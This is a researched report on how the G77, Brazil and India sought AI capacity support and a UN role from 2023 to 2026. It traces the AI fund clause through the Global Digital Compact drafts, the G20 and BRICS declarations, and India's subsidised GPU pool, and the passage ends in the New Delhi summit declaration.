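# The G77, Brazil and India on AI capacity for developing countries and a United Nations role, 2023–2026

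## The G77 and the proposal for a UN AI fund in the Global Digital Compact talks, 2023–2024

AI capacity is a country's ability to build, adapt, use and govern artificial intelligence. It depends on data, skills, institutions, electricity and compute. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Most developing countries have little compute of their own. Since 2023 their governments have asked for outside help in building AI capacity, and many want the United Nations to organise it. The Group of 77 and China made the case in UN negotiations, Brazil as 2024 president of the G20 (the forum of large economies), and India as host of an AI summit in February 2026.

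The Group of 77 and China, or G77, is the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN. Seventy-seven countries founded it in 1964, and it now has over 130 members. China does not consider itself a member but joins the group's statements. The members agree on a common position, which the country in the chair reads out. The chair changes every year, and Cuba held it in 2023 and Uganda in 2024. Members can then speak for themselves, usually endorsing the group's statement before adding their own points. Brazil and India belong to both the G77 and the G20. A G20 president can set an agenda without first clearing it with 130 other governments, and Brazil used its presidency to obtain a ministerial declaration on AI at Maceió in September 2024.

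The idea of a UN fund is closely tied to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023. Its final report came out in September 2024, but a copy leaked in July. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar of internet policy, listed the report's seven recommendations in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024). They were a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a capacity development network, a Global Fund for AI to finance projects in the global South, a data framework, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

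Such ideas needed the agreement of governments to become UN policy, and governments were then negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a text on digital cooperation. Member states adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. It is a political commitment, not a treaty. Two ambassadors drafted it as co-facilitators. One was from Sweden, and the other was from Rwanda in 2023 and from Zambia in 2024.

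### What the G77 asked for before there was a draft

On 25 May 2023 Adiel Guevara Rodríguez, a Cuban diplomat, read the G77's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023) to a session on AI and other emerging technologies. The group treated AI as a new part of the digital divide. It wanted international cooperation to spread knowledge about the technology to developing countries, and it wanted help with capacity-building. It thought the Compact could explore norms and principles for AI if developing countries had a real part in writing them. Its most specific idea was an international technology framework that would give developing countries "preferential access" to advanced technologies and end "discriminatory restrictions". The statement did not propose a fund.

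Four months later the G77's leaders held a summit in Havana on science, technology and innovation, and their declaration did not mention AI. In *Havana declaration*, Digital Watch called this striking, given how much everyone else was talking about AI, and could not tell whether the leaders feared that the topic would draw attention away from the digital divide. The leaders also left out digital public infrastructure, the shared identity and payment systems that India had just promoted as G20 president. Digital Watch speculated that the reason was either a lack of time or Chinese opposition.

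The G77 had returned to AI by 12 February 2024, when Godfrey Kwoba of Uganda delivered its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024). The group now asked for a leading UN role in AI governance and for technology transfer "on favorable terms". It complained that the co-facilitators' issues paper had left out technology transfer, which the group had raised repeatedly. It again gave the technology framework with preferential access as an example of a concrete measure. On the eve of the first draft, the G77 was asking, at least in public, for technology and training on better terms than the market offers, rather than for a fund under the Secretary-General.

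### Two General Assembly resolutions

While the Compact was under negotiation, the General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI, both by consensus. The United States led resolution 78/265 of March 2024, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led resolution 78/311 of July 2024, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. According to DENIC, both were aimed mainly at the global South and meant to keep an AI divide from following the digital one.

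This was useful to the G77 because the two leading AI powers had each endorsed the principle that developing countries need AI capacity. But neither resolution set up a fund, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not oblige anyone to pay, so funding remained a matter for the Compact talks.

### The fund in the zero draft

The co-facilitators issued their first full text, the zero draft, on 1 April 2024. In paragraph 50, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, states request that the Secretary-General establish a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development. The fund would have helped create representative data sets for public uses of AI, supported compute capacity, delivered skills training with technology companies and universities, and promoted AI applications that serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets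 for 2030.

The fund's compute purpose was limited to capacity "that can apply existing AI models to localized data sets". A health ministry, for example, could use such hardware to run an existing model on its own records or adapt it to a local language. The budget was too small for training a frontier model, which takes very large numbers of chips running for months. Paragraph 51 set a target of 100 million US dollars for the fund's launch in 2025, or less than 800,000 dollars per country if spread evenly over the G77's membership. The money would have come from voluntary contributions by governments, companies and foundations.

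The proposal was modest, closer to a training and data programme that included some servers than to a plan to build an AI industry in developing countries.

### The meeting of 5 April 2024

Governments gave their first reactions four days later. The record in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024) is a machine-made transcript with obvious errors, so the wording may not be exact.

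Uganda spoke first, for the G77. The group liked the draft's structure and its measurable commitments, but asked for more time before the first reading on 12 April so that members could consult their capitals. Its main criticism concerned means of implementation, the UN term for the money, technology transfer and training that let developing countries carry out what they agree to. The group wanted these strengthened throughout the text and attached to every objective, arguing that developing countries would otherwise struggle to reach the targets. It also said the draft made many commitments without making clear who was responsible for them.

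The G77 used its sharpest language on technology transfer. It objected to "excessive caveating", meaning the qualifiers "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", and called this unacceptable because it went beyond the 2030 Agenda, the 2015 agreement that contains the Sustainable Development Goals. The qualifiers matter because they allow a company that owns a technology to decline to transfer it.

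The first revision dropped the word "voluntary" from the passage, a partial gain for the G77. But the phrase "on mutually agreed terms", which qualified technology transfer once in the zero draft, qualified it three times in the first revision's chapter on the digital economy, and it remains in the final Compact.

On AI itself the group repeated its call for a leading UN role and described the draft's proposals as "a good basis". That phrase covers the scientific panel, the global dialogue and the fund all together. The group did not mention the fund by name. And it added a condition for all new bodies: states should consider them if they fill gaps or reinforce existing arrangements, "particularly given their budgetary implications" and the UN's shortage of cash. (The transcript has "should already be discussed" at this point. "Only" makes far more sense, and Australia and Costa Rica both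 used "only" for the same idea later in the meeting.)

The United States' position sounds similar to the G77's. It wanted to strengthen existing bodies and avoid duplication, and it named the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Development Programme, as well as the investments of the multilateral development banks. It also wanted recommendations for UN governance of AI to rest on "rigorous analysis" and stay within the mandates of UN entities. It did not mention the fund either. The two sides differed on what they wanted instead of new institutions. The United States thought the existing ones were already doing significant work, while the G77 thought developing countries needed more money and technology, whichever institution delivered them.

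Several likely donors were more direct about funds:

- Canada was "deeply concerned" about the scope and scale of the new institutions, bodies and funds, and about the contributions they would require.
- The United Kingdom asked for "compelling evidence" of a need for new funds, platforms and structures.
- The European Union wanted to know the added value and cost of the new structures, and suggested that other forums might be technically better equipped for AI capacity-building.
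- Japan cited the UN's liquidity crisis and wanted states to look at existing institutions before creating new ones.

The UN's cash shortage seems a weaker argument against the fund than against the panel or the proposed new office, since voluntary contributions would have paid for the fund. The argument still has some force, because a fund needs staff and its donors may give less to existing funds.

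Developing countries took different positions on the fund. Costa Rica welcomed it, along with the panel and the dialogue. The group of French-speaking states, many of them in the G77, wanted a different fund, a voluntary global one against digital illiteracy. Mexico, which is not a G77 member, had questions about how the follow-up proposals would be financed. China aligned itself with the G77, called for the UN to be the main channel of global AI governance and asked for international help with capacity-building, but it too wanted full use of existing mechanisms.

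India also aligned itself with the G77. It then said that it "takes note" of the scientific panel, the coordination mechanism and the funding mechanism, a phrase that signals neither approval nor disapproval in UN usage. It spoke more warmly of connectivity, skills and digital public infrastructure, where it offered its own system as a model for other countries. It criticized the chapter on data, which it said did not do enough for data sovereignty. Brazil did not speak. The G77 statement formally covers both countries, but nothing in the meeting shows either of them pressing for the fund.

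### From a fund to financing options

The clause changed as follows between April and September 2024.

| Text | Paragraph | Request to the Secretary-General | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | 50–51 | Establish a fund for AI and emerging technologies | Target of $100 million at launch in 2025 |
| First revision, 15 May | 60–61 | Establish the same fund | "Initial amount" of $100 million at launch in 2025 |
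| Second revision, 26 June | 62 | Establish a fund for AI; report on progress within 12 months | No sum |
| Third revision, 11 July | 62 | Develop "innovative financing options" | No sum |
| Final text, 22 September | 63 | Develop voluntary financing options that take the Advisory Body's fund proposal into account | No sum |

The first revision, in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), was a little more generous than the zero draft. It no longer restricted the fund's compute purpose to existing models and local data, and it called for the fund to start with 100 million dollars instead of setting that amount as a target. With the same budget, though, the wider wording would not have let the fund buy much more.

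The second revision, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) of 26 June, began to weaken the fund proposal. It kept the fund but dropped the sum, the launch date and the list of purposes, which had included compute, leaving only a general mission to "catalyze" capacity-building. The G77 did better elsewhere in the draft. A new sentence near the beginning stated that closing digital divides requires "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation", which is close to what Uganda had asked for in April.

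The third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dropped both two weeks later. In it, states only invited the Secretary-General to develop financing options for the General Assembly to consider. The co-facilitators replaced the sentence on means of implementation with a principle about enhancing partnerships to provide them. A promise to help developing countries build "AI talent, data and compute capacities" now mentioned only "AI capacities". In other paragraphs, states still encouraged partnerships to widen access to compute and promoted cooperation on "affordable compute resources", but none of those paragraphs specified who would pay.

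The wording on the UN's role also weakened. The G77 had asked for a leading role. States recognised a "central" UN role in the zero draft, a "vital" one in the first revision, a "critical" one in the second and an "important" one in the third, and later versions kept "important".

No available account identifies the state or states that asked for the fund to be removed. The change came after a round of closed consultations that was due to end on 3 July. Canada and the United Kingdom are plausible sources of pressure because they had voiced doubts about new funds in April, but others had voiced doubts about new structures in general, and the G77 itself had raised the question of cost.

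### Breaking the silence

The co-facilitators sent out the third revision on 12 July under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. Delegations had 72 hours to object, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024). DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) explains that if a state objects, only the disputed passages go back into negotiation. This gives whoever drafts the text considerable power over the passages that nobody contests in time.

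Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, names the European Union, the G77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia as objectors. DENIC adds Russia and puts the total at more than ten. According to DENIC, Western critics disliked the chapters on data governance, AI and follow-up, with their new institutions and processes, and thought the text did too little for the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's existing discussion forum on internet policy. The G77's reasons are much harder to establish. The group may have objected because the fund had been removed, but no account gives this as the reason.

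The lists of disputed paragraphs do not support that theory. Surasky reports that the most substantial complaints concerned paragraphs 26 to 28 on internet governance, 49 to 56 on AI governance and 63 to 72 on follow-up. The financing clause, paragraph 62, was just outside these ranges. On 17 July, Veni Markovski of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, sent a mailing list a partial list of disputed paragraphs, which does not include the clause either. But somebody must have reopened it at some stage, because the final version differs considerably from the July one.

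A fourth revision followed on 27 August, again under the silence procedure, with a deadline two days later. This time the objections came from Russia and from individual G77 members, including India, Eritrea and Iran. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) reports that they mainly criticised the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns. The only Indian objection in these talks with a documented reason was therefore not about AI finance. Surasky also heard of clashes inside the G77 during the summer, which is consistent with only some of its members objecting in August.

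### The final clause and the reactions to it

The adopted text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, restored the fund as an idea to consider. In it, states request the Secretary-General to consult potential contributors and the UN system, then develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building. These options must take into account the Advisory Body's recommendations on a Global Fund on AI and complement existing UN funding mechanisms. The July invitation had become a request, and the text again named the fund, but the word "voluntary" now ruled out mandatory state contributions. Guterres responded with a report in 2025 but did not announce a $3 billion target for a Global Fund on AI until the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

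For the G77, this was better than the July draft but clearly worse than the April one. A proposed fund with a sum and a start date had become a report on options, due during the General Assembly session that had opened earlier that month. States did commit to the two other AI proposals, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Those also need some money, but far less of it goes to developing countries.

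Robinah Nabbanja, Uganda's prime minister, spoke for the G77 at the adoption. The text is in the South Centre's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China on the Pact* (2024). In a passage about climate change and environmental degradation, Nabbanja regretted that the Pact fell short on developed countries' obligation to provide means of implementation, including technology transfer and "adequate, sufficient, predictable" finance. On AI, she only welcomed the agreement to start an annual Global Dialogue under the UN, and she did not mention the fund. The word "annual" was in the second revision but is not in the adopted text.

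Critics outside government focused mostly on other parts of the Compact. ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), written in July, raised human rights concerns and noted that the third revision, unlike the earlier ones, was not public. Surasky, however, criticized the finance provisions. He saw "marked setbacks" on finance in the third revision and called the invitation to develop options "timid".

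The Compact's final clause on AI capacity does not include public finance. Up to the second revision, states encouraged "public and private investment" in AI capacity. The third revision, which also removed the fund, dropped the word "public" and shifted the emphasis to the private sector and philanthropy, and the final clause kept that emphasis. The Compact's general paragraph on financing does call on governments to make digital support part of their development assistance, but it sets no amount or deadline and does not mention AI.

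## Brazil's G20 presidency and its later work on AI, 2024–2026

The country that holds the G20 presidency chairs the group for one year. It chooses the themes, convenes the meetings and leads the drafting of declarations, but it cannot bind the other members or spend their money. G20 leaders described the group as "Leaders-led and informal" in their Rio de Janeiro declaration of November 2024. Declarations need consensus, so every member has a veto. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union, all G20 members, had questioned new funds or structures in the Compact talks in April 2024. The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks the summits, calls G20 commitments "politically binding". A government that ignores one may lose some credibility but does not break any law.

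Brazil handled AI in the Digital Economy Working Group, which prepares the annual meeting of digital ministers. Santos, in *G20 Brazil Summit*, lists the group's four priorities for 2024: connectivity, digital government and digital public infrastructure, "information integrity" (largely the fight against disinformation), and AI for inclusive sustainable development and reducing inequalities. The main themes of the presidency as a whole were poverty and inequality, the energy transition and the reform of global governance, and Brazil set up two extra task forces, one on hunger and one on climate.

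### The Brasília seminar

On 17 April 2024 Brazil's science ministry held a seminar in Brasília on AI and inequality, with support from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The chair's summary is the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Social Equity and Sustainable Development*. Governments do not negotiate a chair's summary line by line, so it can be franker than a declaration.

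Much of the discussion was about infrastructure. According to the summary, 80% of data centres are in developed countries, and the gap is even wider for high-performance computing. Participants worried that developing countries would become "mere data exporters". One proposal was for companies to share computing resources with universities, including those in the global South, so that researchers could use good hardware without emigrating. This might slow the brain drain. Participants also distinguished expensive, "futuristic" AI from AI for needs such as medical care, farming and disaster management. The UN fund in the Compact's zero draft would have supported something close to the second kind.

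The other main theme was digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to make critical decisions about its own digital infrastructure and AI. The summary lists four needs for developing countries: trained people, rules for data, investment in computing infrastructure, and regulation of platforms. Its policy conclusions include an "urgent need to prioritize investments in AI infrastructure", particularly in developing countries, but do not specify who should invest. They also do not mention a UN fund, although the Compact's co-facilitators had proposed one 16 days earlier.

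### What ministers agreed in Maceió

G20 digital ministers met in Maceió on 13 September 2024 and adopted the *Maceió Ministerial Declaration on Digital Inclusion for All* (2024). Seven of its 27 paragraphs are about AI.

Ministers committed to using AI for good, to an approach that promotes equitable access to its benefits, and to policies that are "risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly". They also committed to international cooperation and "further discussions", but none of their commitments required governments to spend money.

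They merely recognised the AI divide and the need to narrow disparities between developed and developing countries, which was the G77's main concern. (The G20 text on the British government's website lacks this paragraph. The numbering jumps from 19 to 21, so this may just be a clerical error.)

Ministers called on countries to work together on research and capacity-building, but technology transfer was to be "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms". The G77 had described both qualifiers as unacceptable in New York five months earlier. Brazil, which was both the chair and a G77 member, accepted them, presumably because countries whose companies own the technology would not have agreed otherwise.

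The ministers mentioned compute once in these paragraphs, when they stressed the importance of helping all countries develop expertise, "harnessing data and compute resources". They did not say who would provide these resources or at what price. They discussed financing only for digital infrastructure in general and did not propose a UN institution for AI. They acknowledged the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 and looked forward to the High-level Advisory Body's report.

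An annex on "enabling resources" for AI, which Brazil prepared with UNESCO, goes further by recommending investment in technology and infrastructure, with "targeted support to low- and middle-income countries". But these were the presidency's recommendations, and ministers only welcomed the document. The annex also reports that few G20 countries have detailed strategies for measuring their total spending on AI research and development, which would make any future spending pledge hard to check.

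### The São Luís Declaration

Three days before the ministers met, four of the G20's engagement groups published their own demands in the *São Luís Declaration* (2024), named after the city where the working group had met in June. Engagement groups are bodies of non-government participants that advise the G20. These four represented civil society (C20), trade unions (L20), think tanks (T20) and women's organisations (W20). According to Data Privacy Brasil's *G20 Engagement Groups Issue Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the groups hoped a joint text would carry more weight than separate ones and planned to deliver it in Maceió.

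The groups were more specific about funding than the ministers. They wanted G20 countries to support developing countries' participation in AI through development aid, and considered international and regional financial institutions "vital" for AI research in those countries. They called access to infrastructure, including electricity and computing power, part of "a crucial first step". They also wanted a scientific panel on AI, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, based in the global South.

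Ministers took note of the engagement groups' work in general and named six groups. The L20 was not one of them, though the list ends with "among others". Some of the content overlaps with the L20's. Ministers wanted AI systems to draw on representative data sets, and in November the leaders encouraged companies to consult workers when they introduce digital technologies. The Brazilian government credits the L20 and G20 Social, its forum for non-government groups, with shaping the leaders' text on AI, which is plausible for the passages on work.

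The groups did not get aid money, mandatory disclosure of human rights assessments or reform of intellectual property rules. States agreed to a scientific panel in the Compact, but its zero draft had already included one in April, so the São Luís Declaration can hardly have been the cause.

### The leaders' declaration in Rio

After the ministers met in Maceió, João Brant, a Brazilian official responsible for digital policy, hoped the leaders would refer to the ministers' work, according to DT Next's *G20 nations agree to join efforts to fight disinformation*. The leaders' three paragraphs on AI do not mention Maceió. They also omit compute and technology transfer, which the ministers had at least included. Much of the first of these paragraphs repeats what leaders agreed in New Delhi in 2023, under India's presidency.

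The leaders recognised "the role of the United Nations, alongside other existing fora". The Compact had gone further two months earlier by calling the UN's role important. The leaders also called for capacity-building for developing countries, but did not mention the fund, the scientific panel or the global dialogue in these paragraphs.

Warren (2024), in *The 2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Commitments*, counts 174 commitments in the declaration, five of them in the section on AI. The count is generous, since one of the five is a sentence in which leaders "recognize the need" to use AI's opportunities, but it leaves out the sentences on the UN's role and on capacity-building, which come closest to what the G77 wanted.

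The G20 leaders had looked forward to discussing AI in a high-level initiative or task force under the next presidency. South Africa followed through in 2025 by establishing a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. This gave developing countries another place to discuss AI, but not a source of money or chips.

The G20's informality only partly explains these limited results. Brazil launched a Global Alliance against Hunger and Poverty in the same year and under the same rules, but did not attempt anything similar for AI.

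### The BRICS statement of July 2025

Brazil had a more receptive audience in 2025, when it chaired BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies that includes China, India, Russia and South Africa. None of the rich countries that had doubted the UN fund is a member. BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on AI governance in Rio on 6 July. D'Auria reports that three partner countries, Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, also endorsed it.

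The leaders stated that "The United Nations is Central to Global AI Governance" and wanted a collective effort on governance, including capacity-building, "with the United Nations at its core". The Compact's zero draft had also described the UN's role as "central", but negotiators weakened this to "important".

The leaders declared that all countries "have the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". They supported cooperation to improve access to AI technology and "critical components", which presumably include advanced chips, and to remove barriers to finance for AI research. They also endorsed international technology transfer, balanced against intellectual property rights, but did not use the words "voluntary" or "on mutually agreed terms".

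| | Maceió ministers, 2024 | G20 leaders, 2024 | BRICS leaders, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN role in AI | UN resolutions acknowledged | A role "alongside other existing fora" | "Central" |
| Compute | "Compute resources", no provider | Absent | "Critical components", no provider |
| Technology transfer for AI | "Voluntary", "on mutually agreed terms" | Absent | Present, without those qualifiers |
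| Money for AI capacity | None | None | Fewer barriers to finance; development banks; no sum |

The statement still includes no fund. BRICS leaders pointed to domestic measures and multilateral development banks as ways to address gaps in capacity and infrastructure. They promised to help get the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel working, with meaningful roles for developing countries, but left out the Compact's request for voluntary financing options. Lula said at the summit that AI must not become "a privilege for a handful of countries", according to D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*.

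### Lula in New York and New Delhi

Lula had made a similar argument at the UN General Assembly in September 2024, when he called for intergovernmental governance of AI with a seat for every state. He repeated it on 19 February 2026 at India's AI Impact Summit. He argued that neither China's planned AI cooperation organisation nor the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7 group of rich democracies, could "replace the universality of the United Nations", as quoted in ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*.

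The summit's declaration mentions neither the UN nor multilateralism (Dias, 2026, *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*). Lula reportedly hesitated before endorsing it. In his speech, he had described control of algorithms and infrastructure by a few as "domination". Afterwards he met Google's chief executive and talked about attracting investment in data centres. Opposing such control is compatible with seeking this investment if Brazil can set conditions for the companies, but Brazil also depends on them. Its public sector spent more than 200 million dollars on Google products in three and a half years, according to research that Dias cites.

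### Traces of Brazil's wording in later texts

Brazil's gains were arguably only in wording, since neither the G20 nor the BRICS text gave other developing countries any money or compute for AI. Diplomats usually value agreed language because negotiators often settle a disputed paragraph by returning to words that governments have already accepted. If Brazil's wording was useful in this way, it should appear in later texts.

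Some of the wording from the ministers' meeting in Maceió reappeared in later leaders' texts. G20 leaders in Rio repeated the ministers' sentence on transparency in algorithms and content moderation almost word for word, and they shortened the ministers' call for "inclusive international cooperation" on AI. BRICS leaders reused a phrase from Maceió about digital government services, which "may act as catalysts to inclusion in the digital economy". None of these passages is about compute or funding. Brazil chaired all three meetings, so the repetition may reflect little more than Brazilian drafters reusing their own phrases.

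The evidence for an effect on the UN is weaker still. Ministers met in Maceió only nine days before states adopted the Compact, although they hoped that their earlier discussions would contribute to it. The Maceió text itself borrowed from the UN, taking the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI from the US-led General Assembly resolution of March. There is no documented case of a later UN text on AI taking its wording from Maceió or the BRICS statement.

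Agreed language can also be used against the governments that wanted something stronger. If the G77 again objects to "voluntary" technology transfer, a donor can reply that Brazil and India accepted the word in Maceió. Strong wording agreed in one forum may not be repeated in another. India joined the BRICS consensus that the UN is central to AI governance, but seven months later it hosted the summit whose declaration left the UN out.

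### Brazil's national AI plan

Brazil's government presented its national AI plan in July 2024, with a budget of about 23 billion reais up to 2028. Lula said in New Delhi that the plan aims to improve public services and create jobs, according to News On AIR's *Brazil Advocates Human-Centric AI to Strengthen Social Cohesion and Democracy* (2026).

The largest computing resource is a supercomputer planned for Macaíba, in the northeastern state of Rio Grande do Norte. Vilela (2026), in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, reports that the national science and technology fund will pay the cost of just over 1 billion reais. At recent exchange rates, this is more than the 100 million dollars that the zero draft proposed to launch a UN fund for all developing countries. Companies, universities and public bodies will be able to use the machine to train models and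 develop applications. When the government announced the site in August 2026, it had not yet published the call for bids.

The planned capacity is 7,200 petaflops, against 27 for Santos Dumont, currently Brazil's most powerful supercomputer. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because at this price the larger figure almost certainly measures the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, while supercomputer rankings traditionally measure high-precision arithmetic. A leading AI chip performs one to several petaflops at low precision, so Brazil would be buying the equivalent of a few thousand chips, enough to train useful models in Portuguese but far too few to compete with the largest AI companies. Luciana Santos, the science minister, expects the machine to be among the world's ten most powerful, which seems unlikely if private AI clusters are included.

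A separate project in Rio de Janeiro involves two Chinese companies, Huawei and iFlytek. Vilela puts the public investment at 1.276 billion reais over five years, with operations due to start in July 2027. The plans include more computing capacity, a national language model and Brazil's own software for running such systems. Veja's *Lula anuncia investimentos de R$ 2,3 bilhões em inteligência artificial* (2026) puts the total for the two projects at about 2.3 billion reais, while Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026), which also mentions chip development, puts it at 2.5 billion. Either figure is around a tenth of the plan's original budget.

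Brazil is also using these purchases to seek the technology transfer that the G77 has struggled to obtain at the UN. Bidders for the supercomputer will have to offer technology transfer, research, and work for Brazilian suppliers. The government expects 5,000 people to be trained over five years. The Huawei and iFlytek project also includes technology transfer. Few G77 members can place orders large enough to demand such terms.

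## India's Global South agenda and the AI Impact Summit, 2023–2026

India's offer to other developing countries began with digital public infrastructure. India's own systems include Aadhaar, for digital identity, and DigiLocker, which holds official documents. Chandra Sekhar Pemmasani, a junior telecom minister, told BRICS delegates in August 2026 that public institutions build the foundations, and banks, merchants and government departments build services on top. Aadhaar now covers 1.45 billion identities, according to The Pioneer's *India pitches BRICS cooperation on digital infrastructure, fairer ICT standards* (2026).

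India made digital public infrastructure a theme of its G20 presidency in 2023. That September in New Delhi, G20 leaders welcomed a voluntary framework for building it and India's plan for an online repository where countries could share their systems. They also took note of the One Future Alliance, a voluntary scheme India had proposed to give poorer countries technical help and funding. The 2026 AI summit produced a similar set of voluntary measures.

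In 2026, Pemmasani offered open-source software that other BRICS members could adapt without starting from scratch or paying prohibitive licence fees. The offer is generous, but software can be copied, so India loses nothing if Kenya adopts an Indian identity platform. An hour of computing on a chip, however, is no longer available to a start-up in Bengaluru once it goes to a researcher in Nairobi. This approach therefore suits data sets, open AI models and software much better than compute.

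### The IndiaAI Mission

In March 2024, India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years (a little over 1 billion dollars at recent exchange rates). That is more than ten times the launch target that the Compact's zero draft set for the UN fund. Compute subsidies take more than 40% of the mission's budget, according to an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, cited in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026).

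The state does not buy most of the chips itself. The scheme works as follows:

1. Companies bid to supply time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. A release from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser lists the lowest bid for each type of chip, both by the hour and for a one-month booking.
2. Start-ups, small firms, researchers, universities and government agencies apply for time through an online portal.
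3. The government pays part of the bill. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* puts the subsidy at 40% for running models and building applications, and at 100% for training foundation models, the general-purpose models that others adapt. On a bill of 100 rupees, an application developer would pay 60 and the developer of an approved foundation model nothing.

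Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports 14 successful bidders, with chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon's cloud division and Google. The government had told parliament in August that there were 15 providers.

The pool has grown well beyond its original target of 10,000 GPUs. In March 2026 it had 38,231, available at a subsidised price of around 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) per GPU per hour, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Government bodies ran 78 of the 190 approved projects, and start-ups and small firms ran 46. Later figures for the pool are also just over 38,000 GPUs.

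According to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours by August. The pool's 38,231 chips, running continuously, could supply those hours in about ten days. The government's reply to parliament listed 20 foundation models separately, and training those may use far more. Even so, the number of chips is a poor guide to how much computing Indian researchers receive.

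Spending also lagged behind the budget, at least early on. When the pool had just over 34,000 GPUs, Outlook Business put the subsidies paid out at about 1.1 billion rupees, less than 3% of the compute budget. A slow start is normal for a scheme that pays for use, but it makes the budget a poor measure of what the scheme has delivered.

Under the Mission, Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up, has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and other teams have launched speech, video and multilingual models. The developers keep the intellectual property. The government has also ordered its own computer, with a capacity of about 1.1 exaflops, for a data centre in Delhi. That is less than a sixth of the capacity Brazil plans at Macaíba, if both figures use the same numerical precision.

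AIKosh, a national platform, provides data and ready-made models. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, counted 7,541 data sets and 273 models there in February 2026. Such a platform is much easier to open to foreigners than a pool of chips.

The subsidised chips are for Indians, which is the scheme's main limitation for other developing countries. The Government of India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* describes the users as Indian start-ups and academia. Business Standard expects the successful bidders to offer capacity to global firms as well, but presumably at commercial prices. A country such as Rwanda could copy the scheme's design but would need its own budget and companies willing to install the chips.

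### Is compute the right thing to subsidise?

Sahdev argues that India should spend on good data in its many languages, which nobody else will collect, rather than on computing power. Computing gets cheaper every year without government help and chips soon become obsolete, so in Sahdev's view a compute subsidy mostly speeds up AI development for a few years.

The point about prices is sound in the long run, but a few years matter a good deal in AI, and falling prices do not help a buyer who cannot get the chips. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Indian developers were struggling to secure chips, memory and power even though they had funding. Sahdev's point about data is stronger, since a model trained on little Tamil or Santali will probably serve speakers of those languages badly however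 cheap the hardware becomes.

Subsidies also leave India dependent on foreign suppliers. Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chips underpin the major AI projects of Reliance, Yotta, Larsen & Toubro and Sarvam. India has approved 12 semiconductor projects, three of which have started commercial production, but it is still far from making a leading AI chip. If sovereignty in compute means making the hardware, India cannot achieve it yet, and most of the G77 is even further from doing so. Governments can achieve a more modest form by deciding who gets time on imported chips within their borders, as India already does through the Mission. They would still be exposed to export controls and to Nvidia's decisions about which customers to serve first.

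Start-up executives, researchers and infrastructure providers who spoke to Business Standard (2026) welcomed subsidised compute as an important step but thought it unlikely to close India's capability gap on its own.

### What India wanted from the summit

The AI Impact Summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris, and the first held in a developing country. The Bletchley meeting had focused on the risks of the most advanced models, and India shifted the focus to access and use.

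Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in Paris in February 2025 that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were most lacking. The G77 described the problem in similar terms in New York.

In a February 2026 account of the summit, India's Press Information Bureau complained that advanced AI infrastructure in many countries was "concentrated in the hands of a few corporations", which shaped "who gets to innovate". Its concern was therefore about who makes AI as well as who uses it. The bureau presented the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme of subsidised access, as a different model, whereas Lula's remedy in New Delhi was UN governance.

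### The New Delhi declaration

Participants gathered on 19 February 2026, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published the declaration with its list of endorsers. It follows seven themes, which the hosts called chakras:

- human capital
- access for social empowerment
- trustworthy AI
- energy efficiency
- AI in science
- democratising AI resources
- economic growth and social good

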